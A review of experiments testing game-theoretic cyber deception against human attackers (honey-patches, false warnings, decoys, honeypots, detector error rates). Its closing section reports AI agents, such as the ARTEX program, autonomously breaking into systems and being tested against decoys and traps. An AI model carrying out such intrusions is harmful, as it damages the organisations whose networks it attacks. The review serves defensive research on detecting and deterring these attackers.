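The attackers in *Using Deception in Markov Game to Understand Adversarial Behaviors* (Bhambri, Chauhan and colleagues, 2022) had to do some actual hacking. Eighteen people with experience of finding and exploiting software flaws each received $50 to attack up to three vulnerable programs and read a secret string, or "flag", from each. The researchers randomly assigned each program no protection, a filter in the Snort detector, or a *honey-patch*, which repairs the flaw but secretly sends the attacker to a decoy copy with a fake flag.

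Participants captured the real flag in 13 of 17 attempts on unprotected programs and 11 of 16 attempts on programs with the filter. In 18 attempts on honey-patched programs, they never captured the real flag and took the fake one 12 times. Nobody who took the fake flag realised it was fake until the researchers told them. This is good evidence for honey-patching as a tool, though some of the benefit comes from repairing the flaw.

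Bhambri and colleagues also solved a game in which the attacker chooses a program to exploit and the defender chooses which one to honey-patch. They call the solution a Bayesian Stackelberg equilibrium, although the game has no attacker types. The equilibrium cannot be compared with the participants' choices of target, because everyone attacked the programs in the same order. No participant played against the equilibrium defence, because the researchers assigned the defences at random.

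The experiment provided better inputs for the model. An expert had assumed that attackers would capture the real flag 40% of the time despite a honey-patch, but the measured rate was zero. Yet the recommended probability of honey-patching the first program rose only from 46% to 50%, so this large error had little effect on the advice. Bhambri and colleagues also report that the expert's inputs overstated the defender's payoff early in the game. However, the payoffs under the expert's inputs and the measured inputs were both calculated with the model, and nobody measured what the defender gained against the participants.

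### Warnings that are sometimes false

A defender who can monitor only a few computers might put warnings on others. In *Towards a Cognitive Theory of Cyber Deception*, Cranford, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021) tested how people respond when some warnings are bluffs. Each player acts as a company insider trying to steal data from one of six computers, while analysts monitor two of the six. For each computer, the screen shows the gain, the penalty and the chance that an analyst is monitoring it. After the player picks a computer, a message may warn that an analyst is monitoring it, and the player decides whether to go ahead or withdraw for zero points.

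The warning always appears when an analyst is watching. When nobody is watching, it appears just often enough to make going ahead a fair bet. If *m* is the chance of an analyst, *R* the reward and *L* the penalty, the probability of a false warning on an unwatched computer is

$$q=\frac{mL}{(1-m)R}$$

One computer in the experiment has a reward and a penalty of 5 each and a 36% chance of being watched by an analyst. The defender therefore warns falsely 56% of the time when nobody is watching. Warnings appear 72% of the time and half of them are true, so an attack after a warning earns nothing on average.

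Warnings appear two-thirds of the time, averaged over the computers. The theory assumes that attackers withdraw after every warning and attack otherwise, which gives an attack rate of 33%. Among the 290 online workers in the final sample, those who saw warnings attacked 79% of the time. A second group, who also saw how often each computer's warnings were false, attacked 81% of the time. Without any warnings, people attacked 98% of the time.

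The forecast was far off, but this is weaker evidence of human irrationality than it first seems. Attacking and withdrawing have the same expected payoff after a warning, so a perfectly rational player could attack every time. The 33% forecast assumes that indifferent attackers do what suits the defender, a convention that caused trouble in several of the games described earlier. The experiment shows that people do not follow this convention, and rational choice theory does not require them to. If the defender made the warnings slightly more honest, attacking after one would lose points on average. A rational attacker would then withdraw, and the test would be much more informative.

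The fair bet is also why attackers' total scores did not differ between the groups. Players who withdrew after a false warning missed a gain, and those who withdrew after a true one avoided a loss. With *q* set by the formula, these effects cancel on average. In the example above, a player expects 1.4 points without warnings and the same with them, whether the player obeys or ignores them.

The scheme is therefore worth recommending only to a defender who cares about something other than the attackers' points, such as the number of unwatched computers they break into. It helped on that measure, but less than the theory predicted. With warnings, people attacked about 80% of the unwatched computers they selected, compared with nearly all without warnings and a predicted 50%.

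### Memory as a predictor

Cranford and colleagues explain the high attack rate with *instance-based learning*. In this theory, people do not calculate probabilities. They recall what happened in similar situations and choose the option with the best remembered results. Recent and frequent events come to mind more easily. If outcome $x_i$ occurred $t_i$ rounds ago, a simplified version of the expected result of attacking is

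$$V=\frac{\sum_i t_i^{-0.5}\,x_i}{\sum_i t_i^{-0.5}}$$

Suppose a player ignored a warning one round ago and gained 5, after losing 5 both nine and sixteen rounds ago. These outcomes have weights of 1, 1/3 and 1/4, so their weighted average is about 1.3. The player expects to gain that much by ignoring the next warning and attacks, despite having lost two times out of three. The full model also adds random noise to memory and gives more weight to past situations that resemble the current one.

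With recency alone, an earlier version of the model attacked after about 50% of warnings, while people attacked after more than 70%. The later version also stores the outcome the player expected. If a player expects to gain 3 but loses 5, the model stores both numbers, which weakens the effect of the loss. Cranford and colleagues describe this as a form of confirmation bias, because early success makes a player slower to learn from later losses.

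With this change, the model's attack rate differed from people's by about 4 percentage points in a typical trial, and the correlation across trials was 0.72. The model also reproduced the variation among players, nearly half of whom attacked more than 95% of the time. The researchers kept most of the model's parameters at standard values, which makes the fit more impressive. But they revised its structure after the first version, so its results were not predictions made in advance.

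The model did worse for the group who knew how often warnings were false, predicting too few attacks with a typical error of 13 points. A version that ignored the extra information had a typical error of 4 points. Cranford and colleagues conclude that people did not use the information or did not know how to. But people may have understood from it that attacking was a fair bet, in which case those who enjoy gambling had no reason to stop.

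Quantal response predicts a total attack rate of at most 67% in the same experiment. Attacking and withdrawing are equally good after a warning, so a quantal attacker goes ahead half the time, for any value of *λ*. The rest of the total comes from attacks made without a warning. This prediction is much closer to the observed 79% than the equilibrium's 33% is, but the memory model's prediction is closer still.

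Gutierrez and colleagues compared an instance-based memory model with four simpler learning rules, including Thompson sampling, which keeps a probability distribution for each computer's chance of being real, draws a value from each and attacks the computer with the best draw. The memory model matched people's behaviour most closely against the fixed and adaptive defences. Against the adaptive defence it averaged 199 points, compared with 173 for the players and between 265 and 332 for the other rules. Thompson sampling did better against the static random defence, where its predictions of how often players chose the best computer were off by 7 percentage points, compared with 15 for the memory model.

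The memory model had an advantage in this comparison because the researchers tuned three of its parameters separately for each defence, using data from the same players they then tested it on. A fairer test would be to tune the model on one defence and predict behaviour against another. None of the five models was an equilibrium attacker. Holt and Palfrey compared quantal response only with the Nash equilibrium, so none of these studies compared quantal response directly with instance-based learning.

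Quantal response needs one parameter and gives average frequencies, which a defender can use directly in a Stackelberg calculation. Instance-based learning predicts how a particular person's next choice depends on their last few, so it is more useful against an attacker who returns repeatedly. Cranford, Aggarwal and colleagues drew on such a model to develop a warning scheme that changes during play. The 2021 paper describes early results of this kind as slight improvements over schemes that assume perfect rationality.

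### When attacking is a fair bet

In two other experiments, half of the machines were honeypots and attackers could lose as much on a honeypot as they could gain from a real machine. The deterrence threshold *G*/(*G* + *L*) is then 50%, so an attacker who cannot tell the machines apart has no reason either to attack or to stay away. The equilibrium therefore does not usefully predict what attackers will do, but other influences on them become easier to see.

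*Influence of Network Size on Adversarial Decisions in a Deception Game* (Katakwar, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2020) varied the size of the network and, with it, the number of test probes players could make. Sixty online workers played 29 rounds with two, six or twelve servers. Probes gave false answers in 14 of the rounds, which made them nearly worthless. Players declined to attack 52% of the time with two servers, 6% with six and 3% with twelve, although the share of honeypots was always the same.

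Katakwar and colleagues attribute the change to memory, since players can keep track of two servers more easily than twelve. Quantal response offers a simpler explanation. When all options are equally good, a quantal attacker chooses among them at random, and declining to attack is one option out of three in the small network but one out of thirteen in the large one. Players would therefore decline 33%, 14% and 8% of the time in the small, medium and large networks, which matches the direction of the observed change but understates its size. The honeypot games described earlier would predict no effect of network size, because they depend on the share of servers that are honeypots. If the effect also occurs outside the laboratory, a share of honeypots that deters people in a small test network may fail to deter them in a large one.

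In *Decoys in Cybersecurity*, Aggarwal, Du and colleagues (2021) tested disguises like those in the signalling games. Forty-eight people who had passed a security knowledge test spent an hour using typed commands to attack a simulated network of 20 real machines and 20 honeypots. They gained 100 points for stealing a file from a real machine and lost 100 for stealing one from a honeypot. For one group, the honeypots had telltale features, such as an outdated operating system and a slow response. For another, the honeypots looked like real machines. For a third, the real machines also had the telltale features of honeypots.

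Both kinds of disguise led people to attack honeypots more often and steal more files from them. Disguising the real machines as well made no measurable difference, but with only 13 and 21 people in the two disguised groups, the study could have missed a moderate effect. In the third group, the appearances were almost exactly swapped, so anyone who realised this could have told every machine apart. A Bayesian attacker would have had a good chance to learn this, because the score changed after each theft, but these players apparently gained little from it within an hour. The signalling game of Carroll and Grosu has no equilibrium with swapped appearances like these, because attackers would see through them.

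### Professionals in a network with decoys

The Tularosa study is the largest of these experiments with experts. US government researchers ran it with professional red teamers, whose job is to attack networks with the owner's permission. *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues, 2021) reports results for 123 of the 139 participants. Each participant spent a day on a private copy of a network of 50 real machines, with instructions to gather information and find ways in.

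For about half of the participants, the network also contained 50 decoys. These answered scans like real machines, but every attempt to break into them failed. Regardless of whether decoys were present, the researchers told about half of the participants that there might be deception on the network. Some participants therefore expected decoys that did not exist, and others met decoys without expecting them.

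One measure of progress was how many alerts participants set off by attacking real machines with EternalBlue, a well-known method of breaking into Windows computers. The table gives the average per participant.

| | Not told of deception | Told there might be deception |
|---|---|---|
| No decoys | 3.87 | 3.82 |
| Decoys | 2.90 | 0.87 |

Decoys slowed the attackers, especially those who had heard about them. In the groups with decoys, 52% of the commands that included a machine's address were directed at a decoy, and every participant set off a decoy alert before reporting a successful break-in on a real machine. Thirteen people stole valuable files from the network without decoys and six from the network with them, a difference just short of statistical significance.

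Participants who had been warned about deception touched their first decoy after 12 minutes on average, compared with 21 minutes for the others. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues think the warned participants were hunting for the deception. They were also half as likely to try to log in to a decoy, but they made less progress on the real machines too, so this doesn't necessarily mean they had learned to avoid decoys. The one participant who correctly identified some decoys also mistook several real machines for fakes.

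Warning people about decoys that did not exist had no statistically significant effect, although some participants blamed their failures on imaginary deception and one complained that the network was "filled with deception". Rowe and colleagues had suggested protecting networks by spreading such false warnings. The result is evidence against relying on them alone, but Ferguson-Walter and colleagues suspect that their simulated network had too few ordinary faults. On a real network, many such faults would look like traps to someone expecting them.

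These findings are useful advice, but a few of the reported differences could be due to chance. The researchers compared the groups on many measures and, for lack of space, reported only the significant differences, some of which are only just significant. The overall pattern is therefore more convincing than any single number.

The study did not test an equilibrium, because nobody assigned payoffs to the participants' choices and so there was no predicted attack rate to compare with the observed one. The deterrence models suggest why people kept attacking a network in which half the machines were decoys. A red teamer who touches a decoy loses only some time, so the deterrence threshold is very high. *Informing Autonomous Deception Systems with Cyber Expert Performance Data* (Major, Souza and colleagues, 2021) proposes estimating the payoffs from the Tularosa records with inverse reinforcement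 learning, a method that infers what people value from what they do. Researchers could then solve the game and check its forecast, ideally on participants whose records were not used to estimate the payoffs.

### How far the results carry over to real attackers

The stakes in these experiments were small. In the warning experiment, the worst penalty cost a player 20 cents, while a real intruder may risk prison. Cranford and colleagues reply that their model can handle any payoffs because it works from expected outcomes, but its forecasts for high stakes could still be wrong. The quantal response model implies that stakes matter. If the payoffs in Holt and Palfrey's game were ten times as large and *λ* stayed the same, the predicted rate of attacks on site 1 would fall from 59% to about 37%, close to the equilibrium. People may not become that much more careful when more money is involved,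 and the experiment did not test this by varying the stakes.

The participants may also differ from real attackers. Most were students or online workers, and even professional red teamers have permission to attack. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues argue that red teamers are the closest group available for a controlled study, and note that nobody has properly documented how they differ from criminals. The red teamers in their study had only a day, though more than half said such a job normally takes them a week or more. With more time they might have recognised the decoys, so the study may overstate how long simple decoys keep working. But the researchers expect more realistic decoys to work better.

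A simple screen with a few buttons leaves out most of what an intruder does, but that simplicity favours the theory when its forecast is tested. Holt and Palfrey's students knew every payoff, faced the same opponent 40 times and saw the result each time, whereas real attackers rarely know the defender's payoffs and get much less practice. If people do not reach the equilibrium under these conditions, they seem unlikely to reach it in a company's network, unless experience or competition among criminals weeds out those who choose badly. Laboratory support for the theory's advice on decoys may not carry over to real networks, because a decoy that fools people who see only a label and two numbers may not fool someone who can inspect the machine.

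These experiments also leave out the private player types that make the models Bayesian. In Holt and Palfrey's game, neither side has any private information. In the other experiments, attackers don't know which machines are watched or fake, but they all have the same payoffs. Researchers could easily run a direct test by giving players the two sets of illustrative payoffs from Commey and colleagues' honeypot game, letting other participants decide when to deploy a honeypot, and checking whether the naive type stays away and the sophisticated type attacks one time in twelve.

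## Deployed systems: detectors and honeypots in real use

A game that includes a detector needs the detector's true and false positive rates as inputs. Commey and colleagues assume these rates, while Lisý and colleagues take them from measured curves. Most published rates come from public datasets of recorded traffic, so a defender who uses them in a game assumes the detector will perform equally well on their own network.

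### Where published error rates come from

CIC-IDS2017 is one of the most widely used intrusion detection datasets. The Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity built a test network, generated ordinary traffic with programs trained on human behaviour, ran attacks over several days, and recorded the traffic. Another program turned the recording into about 2.8 million flows, which are statistical summaries of single connections. Each flow is labelled as benign or as a kind of attack.

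Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen went through this process by hand in *Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset* (2021) and had to rebuild or relabel more than 20% of the traffic. The program that built the flows mishandled the closing of connections, so it cut the last few packets off many connections and recorded those packets as separate flows. These leftover flows made up 26% of the dataset. The labels depended only on addresses and time, so any connection from the attacking machine during an attack counted as part of it. In the rebuilt data, 679 flows were labelled as one type of web attack, but the attacker had sent data in only 27 of them.

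Some of these errors made detectors look worse than they were. Infected machines in the test network tried to contact their controller, which rejected two out of three attempts. The dataset labelled all the attempts as malicious, and the detector learned to recognise failed connections instead of the infection. Correcting the data raised the detector's F1 score for this traffic from 60% to 99%. The average F1 score stayed at 99% because ordinary traffic and a few large attacks dominate it, so the average did not show the problem.

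Liu, Engelen and colleagues (2022), in *Error Prevalence in NIDS datasets*, extended the audit to the dataset's 2018 successor. According to *Network Intrusion Datasets* (2025), labelling traffic by time and address is common, and dataset errors often go unreported.

Researchers can have accurate labels and still test a detector badly. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp et al., 2022) catalogues mistakes that inflate results. One of them, mentioned by Zaro (2026) in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, is data snooping, in which a detector is trained with information it would not have in real use. This happens easily with network traffic because one attack can produce thousands of nearly identical flows. If researchers split the flows at random, they train the detector on some of these near-duplicates and test it on the rest.

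In *An Empirical Evaluation of Validation Practices for Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, Campos compared different ways of splitting CIC-IDS2017 into training and test data. With a random split, the best F1 score was 99.7%. When Campos kept all the flows from each attack campaign together, so that no campaign appeared in both training and test data, the best score was 59.6% and the detector missed more than half of the attack flows. On a corrected version of the same data, the best score was 94.9%. The 59.6% and 94.9% scores are each the best of eight settings, so they are probably a little optimistic. However, some of the campaigns used tools that were absent from the training data, which makes the test quite demanding.

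### Traffic that changes and attacks that do not

Even a well-tested detector can get worse as traffic changes. Zaro trained detectors on the earlier traffic in the corrected CIC-IDS2017 data and set thresholds so that 1% of benign flows would raise an alert. On the later traffic, the false positive rate was between 1.4% and 1.6%. The recording covers only five days on one test network, so a company that leaves a threshold alone for a year could see a much larger change.

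Recorded attacks also cannot react to the detector. Zaro tested two possible reactions. The first was to alter known attacks, for example by changing packet sizes and timing, with changes that at most roughly doubled a typical measurement. The four detectors still caught between 91% and 99.7% of these flows. For the second, Zaro removed one family of attacks at a time from the training data and tested the detectors on the missing family. Average detection fell to 76% for the best detector and 23% for the worst.

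This matters for the classification games, where the attacker picks from a list of possible patterns. If the list contains only variations on known attacks, the game will probably overstate how many attacks the detector catches, because a capable attacker can switch to a different kind. A typical test set does little to help extend the list. *Deep Learning for Contextualized NetFlow-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) notes that most benchmarks rely on synthetic or test-network traffic with few kinds of attack.

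### False alarms in security operations centres

Field figures on false alarms are rare. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) cites measurements from one large security operations centre, where only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a real attack. A better-known figure, 99%, comes from the title of a 2022 paper by Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, *99% False Positives*. That paper is a qualitative study of analysts' views on alarms, so the figure should not be used in a model as a measured rate.

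The 0.01% figure does not determine the detector's false positive rate either. A detector with a 0.1% false positive rate would produce it if one event in ten million were an attack and the detector caught every attack. One attack can also set off many alerts, and analysts may overlook some real attacks. The figure is far below the 14% of alerts that would be real under Commey and colleagues' error rates if 1% of visits were attacks. If only one alert in 10,000 is real, deploying a honeypot after each alert is worthwhile only if the benefit of stopping an attack is at least about 10,000 times the cost of responding to a false alarm.

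### How a wrong error rate changes the advice

In the honeypot game of Commey and colleagues, let *b* be the share of visits that are attacks, $C_h$ the cost of a honeypot, $P_n$ the penalty for treating a normal user as an attacker, and *V* the difference a honeypot makes when there is an attack. Deploying one after an alert pays when

$$\frac{b}{1-b}>\frac{FPR}{TPR}\cdot\frac{C_h+P_n}{V-C_h}$$

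With the paper's payoffs and mix of attackers, the last fraction is about 0.07, so the smallest share of attacks that justifies a response is almost proportional to the false positive rate. The next table applies the formula to several of Campos's results, using false positive rates calculated from the precision, recall and number of flows of each kind that Campos reports.

| Source of the error rates | True positive rate | False positive rate | Smallest share of attacks that justifies a response |
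|---|---|---|---|
| Commey and colleagues' assumptions | 78% | 5% | 0.45% |
| 2017 data, random split | 99.7% | 0.1% | 0.007% |
| 2017 data, whole campaigns held out | 47% | 2.9% | 0.43% |
| Corrected 2017 data, whole campaigns held out | 91% | 0.3% | 0.025% |
| Trained on 2017 data, tested on 2018 data (random forest) | 68% | 11% | 1.1% |
| Trained on 2018 data, tested on 2017 data (AdaBoost) | 63% | 32% | 3.4% |

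The values in the last column differ by a factor of about 500, although all of Campos's tests use two closely related datasets with similar attacks. If 0.1% of visits to a company are attacks, the second row implies that the company should respond to every alert, while the last row implies that it should respond to none.

These figures treat the share of attacks as fixed. If attackers respond to the defence, the recommended response changes in steps as the false positive rate rises. In the version of the game with 100 potential attackers among 10,000 visits and the same illustrative attacker payoffs as before, the defender should respond to every alert if the false positive rate is below 4.7%, to five alerts in nine if it is between 4.7% and 11.2%, and to none if it is higher. Within the middle range the advice stays the same, but the predicted share of naive attackers who attack rises from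 5% at a false positive rate of 5% to 20% at 6% and 81% at 10%. Zaro measured a drift of about half a percentage point within a single week. In this game, a rise from 5% to 5.5% would more than double the predicted share, to about 12%, so the forecast would be unreliable even if attackers followed the equilibrium exactly.

The defender's losses depend on whether it overestimates or underestimates the false positive rate. Suppose the actual rate is 5%. A defender who thinks it is 12% will ignore all alerts, which draws in every attacker, and will lose 3,800 points per 10,000 visits. A defender who thinks it is 3% will respond to every alert and lose about 2,090, almost the same as in equilibrium. But if the actual rate is 32%, responding to every alert loses about 10,100 points, far more than ignoring them all. A company can estimate its false positive rate by counting alerts on its own network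 for a few weeks, since nearly all of them will be false. It cannot measure its true positive rate this way, because it does not know which attacks it missed.

### A Bayesian honeypot game on the open internet

Field tests of Bayesian honeypot games are very rare. Schneider, Fraunholz and Krohmer (2021), in *A Qualitative Empirical Analysis of Human Post-Exploitation Behavior*, solved such a game and built a honeypot that follows the solution. In their game, an attacker faces a system that is a honeypot with probability 10% and a real machine otherwise. The attacker decides whether to attack or give up, and the defender can then allow or block the attacker's command. A honeypot can also reply with an insult, which the researchers hoped would provoke human intruders into revealing something about themselves.

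The attacker's payoff combines the value of a successful break-in, the satisfaction of winning, the pleasure of exploring, prestige among other hackers, and effort. The honeypot's payoff rises with insight into the attacker and falls when the honeypot behaves implausibly. Schneider and colleagues used their judgement to assign whole numbers to these quantities and reported exactly one equilibrium. In it, the attacker always attacks, a real machine always blocks, and a honeypot allows, blocks or insults, each with probability one third.

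If the attacker is certain to attack, randomising among allowing, blocking and insulting is optimal only when all three have the same payoff. Any other mixture would then be an equilibrium too, including allowing every command, so the payoffs give no reason to prefer the one-third mixture to an ordinary honeypot. The equal split probably arises because the software that Schneider and colleagues used approaches an equilibrium through quantal response, which splits evenly between equally good options.

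The researchers ran three honeypots on rented cloud servers. The first followed the one-third rule, the second used probabilities from Heliza, an earlier honeypot that had learned its behaviour from attackers, and the third was a control that allowed every command. To attract people instead of automated programs, the researchers chose strong passwords, blocked addresses after repeated failed logins, and leaked working passwords on text-sharing websites.

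| Honeypot | Sessions | Median length | Mean length | Sessions with at most one command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-third rule | 14 | 119 s | 330 s | 7% |
| Heliza's settings | 67 | 170 s | 420 s | 22% |
| Control | 149 | 235 s | 423 s | 34% |

The honeypot based on the game held intruders for the shortest time, and neither of the unusual honeypots did better than the control. This is weak evidence against the rule. Sessions lasted from a few seconds to about 15 minutes, when the software usually ended them, so the average of 14 sessions could easily be off by 100 seconds. Nine of the 67 sessions on the second honeypot also probably came from the same person, so the sessions are not all independent.

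The control and the Heliza copy went online on 5 October 2018 and the third honeypot 11 weeks later, so session counts are a poor measure of which honeypot was more attractive. The visitors also seem to have differed, judging by the last column. The three machines behaved identically until someone typed a command, so most of the difference between 7% and 34% must come from chance or from who happened to visit.

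The forecast that attackers always attack appears to fail in 66 of the 230 sessions (29%), where the intruder logged in and issued at most one command. Schneider and colleagues suggest that many of these visitors were merely curious whether the leaked password worked. They also consider whether attackers were more suspicious than the model assumes, but it is then unclear why they logged in at all. Some may have been checking the password for later use, which would make the login the first step of an attack. The model does not specify which of these actions counts as attacking. The logs also omit everyone who saw the password and stayed away, so they cannot be used to measure how often people choose to attack.

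The intruders' commands are more informative than the averages. Intruders usually repeated a command after a block or an insult, and neither response revealed a new tool or download address in any session. One intruder, probably the one with nine sessions, tried to install cryptocurrency-mining software, then to delete the whole system, and later to set up a firewall. The honeypot's ordinary function of saving a copy of every download was more useful than its insults. A long session full of repeated commands would count as a success by the usual measures, but the defender learns nothing from it, so it is worthwhile only if the defender wants to waste the intruder's time.

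### Heliza and the game that came before it

Heliza's designers, Wagener, State and colleagues, first tried a game whose numbers came partly from real attacks. For *Self Adaptive High Interaction Honeypots Driven by Game Theory*, they ran an ordinary honeypot in early 2009 and recorded 637 successful logins. They used these sessions to estimate how likely an intruder is to run each program next, given the last one run. In the game, the honeypot chooses how often to block a program, and the attacker chooses how often to respond to a block by retrying, looking for an alternative, or quitting.

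Testing every combination of strategies on the internet would have taken 2,684 different honeypots, so Wagener and colleagues simulated them instead. In one version of the game, the attacker's payoff compares the path an attacker takes through the programs with the most likely path to the same goal:

$$R_{\text{attacker}}=\frac{P(\text{path taken})}{P(\text{most likely path})},\qquad R_{\text{honeypot}}=1-R_{\text{attacker}}$$

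If the usual path to a goal has a probability of 20% and blocking forces the attacker onto a path with a probability of 5%, the attacker gets 0.25 and the honeypot 0.75. Taking the probabilities from data is an improvement on choosing numbers by judgement. But recorded sessions show only what intruders did, so the designers had to decide what those actions were worth. Their formula assumes that attackers dislike unusual paths and that the honeypot gains as much from each detour as the attacker loses.

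In equilibrium, the honeypot blocks 10% of programs about half the time and 90% the rest of the time, an average of 47%, and attackers quit after roughly a third of blocks. In *Self-Adaptive Honeypots Coercing and Assessing Attacker Behaviour*, Wagener (2011) reports that a honeypot with these blocking rates ran for nine days in January 2010. Its 31 attackers entered about 55% more commands on average than those on the original honeypot. Wagener calls the results possibly premature because the run was short and took place a year after the original honeypot's. If the count includes repeated attempts, some of the increase comes from intruders retyping blocked commands. Wagener did not compare how often attackers quit after a block with the predicted third, which would have tested the forecast directly.

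Heliza used reinforcement learning, a method that tries different actions and gradually favours those that earn the most reward, rather than solving a game. Wagener's reasons for the change were that the game's equilibrium depended on one particular set of recorded sessions, assumed rational attackers, and used the same blocking rate for every command. Heliza could allow a command, block it, run something else in its place, or insult the intruder. Wagener rewarded it either for getting intruders to use their own tools or for keeping them busy.

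The best response depended on both the intruder's command and the defender's aim. To collect tools, Heliza learned to allow a common download program, but faking that program's output worked better for wasting intruders' time. After 347 attacks, intruders had tried to run their own tools about three times as often as on an ordinary honeypot. Wagener notes that part of this increase comes from attempts that Heliza blocked. Heliza's early choices also drove some intruders away, so it held them longer than the ordinary honeypot only after about 30 attacks, and a small company might wait a long time for that many.

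Heliza's insults worked better than those in the later test, as only 15% of the 86 attackers it insulted left immediately. Some replied in Romanian from German, French or Spanish IP addresses, which suggested that they were working through machines they had already taken over. Later designers mostly kept reinforcement learning but stopped modelling the interaction with the attacker as a game. Several adaptive honeypots listed in *An Adaptive Multi-Layered Honeynet Architecture for Threat Behavior Analysis via Deep Learning* (2025) use this kind of learning, and one adds a large language model to write the replies.

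Reinforcement learning finds what works against the attackers it encounters, without assuming what they want. But Heliza treats attackers' behavior as fixed, so its rules may stop working if attackers learn how it behaves and change their methods. Game-theoretic models were meant to handle this kind of adaptation.

### Honeypots that outsiders can recognise

Honeypots on the public internet can often be told apart from real machines, although many of the placement games assume that the two look identical. Morishita and colleagues found 19,000 honeypots by their default responses. *Is That Really My X-Ray?* (2026) also cites one study that reliably exposed simple honeypots across the internet and another that found thousands that were poorly configured. *Time-to-Lie* (2024) reports a scan of devices that appeared to be industrial controllers. Two classification methods agreed on 3,176 addresses,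 of which they classified 2,811 as real devices and 365 (11%) as honeypots.

Honeypot recognition can miss honeypots and flag real devices. *WiP* (2024), a paper on combining several layers of deception, describes a public search engine for internet devices that scores addresses by how likely they are to be honeypots. In one study of industrial honeypots, only 70% of the addresses it flagged were honeypots. At that rate, an attacker who avoided every address with a high score would also avoid three real devices for every seven honeypots. Those real devices would get the kind of protection that Rowe and colleagues wanted from fake honeypots, at no cost to their owners.

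Researchers identified 17 online honeypots that imitate fuel-tank gauges, and the public score caught nine of them with no false alarms. If attackers could detect honeypots at that rate, the deterrence formula from the signalling games would require about 0.7 honeypots per real machine, compared with 0.33 if attackers could not tell the two apart. Both figures assume that an attacker gains 10 from a real machine and loses 30 on a honeypot. If a test detected every honeypot, no number of them would deter attackers. The 17 are only the honeypots that the researchers found, so the score's true detection rate may be lower.

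All the scans share the same problem: they count only the honeypots that someone recognised, so a perfectly disguised one would be counted as a real device. *Analysis of Publicly Accessible Operational Technology and Associated Risks* (2025) warns that scanners probably mistake some honeypots for real equipment and some real equipment for honeypots. Careful design also helps honeypots avoid recognition. *HoneySat* (2025) describes a honeypot that imitates a satellite system. Its developers put several copies online, and the same search engine labelled none of them as honeypots. One intruder stayed for two hours. But the test covered only a few copies that had just gone online, and an expert might still recognise a honeypot that passes an automated check.

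The scans are also of limited relevance to decoys inside a company's network, which a public search engine cannot reach. An intruder there has to check for decoys directly, and each check takes time and may raise an alarm. The Tularosa study, in which only one professional recognised any decoys, is better evidence for this setting.

Attackers also do not always act on what they could find out. The intruder with nine sessions kept returning to a machine that blocked commands and replied with insults, and seems to have blamed the network configuration. Wagener noticed that some of Heliza's visitors thought the insults came from other intruders on the same machine. A Bayesian attacker who knew that honeypots sometimes insult people would have become far more suspicious, but these intruders apparently had not considered that a honeypot might do this. A model could give attackers a wrong belief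 about how honeypots behave, although that belief may not last once attackers use AI agents to check for honeypots.

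## Experiments with AI agents as attackers

In an attack by an AI agent, a language model chooses a command, a program runs it with ordinary hacking tools, and the model reads the output before choosing the next command. These attackers change some of the quantities in the games, including the attacker's loss from touching a honeypot. An agent loses little more than computing time, so like other cheap automated attackers it is very hard to deter.

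Agents can also attack repeatedly. A group running them around the clock might make the roughly 10,000 attempts that Xu and colleagues' simulated attackers needed. The agents need to keep records to learn from these attempts, and some already do. In *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*, Roh, Ryu and colleagues (2026) recorded 176 runs of ARTEX, an open-source attack program that coordinates several agents and stores its findings in a database. In 147 of the runs, ARTEX's tools returned records from other tasks.

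AI agents are convenient research subjects because an agent without stored records can start from the same state any number of times, with and without decoys, whereas a person remembers having attacked a network before. However, a hundred runs of one model are more like a hundred choices by one person than one choice each by a hundred people. Results from human subjects also may not apply to agents. A model may have learned some human biases from its training text, but it doesn't necessarily share the memory effects that explained how people responded to false warnings.

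### How common AI attackers are

Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot*, a decoy server designed to catch AI agents, had logged about 16.6 million interactions by June 2026. In an earlier three-month period with more than eight million interactions, only a handful of sessions appeared to come from agents.

The database *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026) lists 80 published cases of AI-assisted attacks in 2025 and 177 in 2026 up to 17 November. In most cases, a person used AI as an assistant, but the share in which the AI carried out at least part of the attack rose from 16% to 45%. Since 2023, the database has recorded 25 attacks in which the AI ran on its own.

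As of 3 November, experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in line with the number of flaws AI was helping to uncover, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). Three weeks later, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The agency named ARTEX as the main program involved. It said such programs are fast, exhaustive and cheap to run, but exploit no new kinds of weakness and are noisy enough to detect easily.

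Security companies have seen the same kind of attacker. GreyNoise's *Agents Gone Wild* describes an AI-run campaign against the print-management software PaperCut. The company observed the campaign from 31 August on sensors that work much like honeypots. In *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks*, Dekel and Fakterman (2026) tracked campaigns in which autonomous agents used standard tools to break into several kinds of system.

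A defender cannot use these figures to set a prior probability that an intruder is an AI agent, because the database counts only what somebody noticed and wrote up, and noisy agents are the easiest to notice. The NCSC warns that later programs may be stealthier.

### Removing a weakness and adding a trap

Four trials from 2026 tested deception against AI agents. All four included runs with no defence, as did Perry's test of a language model as the attacker. Only one of the four also tested an ordinary security fix without deception. That trial, Ghifiardi's *Optional Traps* (2026), used a mock records service with a debugging page that leaked the key to the records. A small language model with 4 billion parameters attacked three versions of the service, 20 times each. It could make up to eight web requests per session, and its instructions told it where to look.

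| Version of the service | Sessions in which the agent took the records | Sessions in which the service cut the agent off |
|---|---|---|
| Leak left in place | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Leak removed | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Leak replaced by a fake key that triggers an alarm | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

The middle row shows that removing the leak was enough to stop every theft, and the fake key added only detection. Without that row, the fake key would have seemed to stop the thefts. Ghifiardi concludes that prevention comes from closing real weaknesses. But the leak was the service's only planted weakness, so removing it left no thefts for deception to prevent. Deception is more useful against weaknesses that the owner has not found, which this experiment did not test.

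In an earlier test, Ghifiardi had placed the decoys beside the leak instead of replacing it. A somewhat larger model ignored them, read the real key and took the records in six requests. An agent that already has a working route has no reason to explore. Ghifiardi ran only one session with each of two kinds of decoy, but the outcome is similar to that in *Perry*, where the well-informed attacker went straight to the valuable machines.

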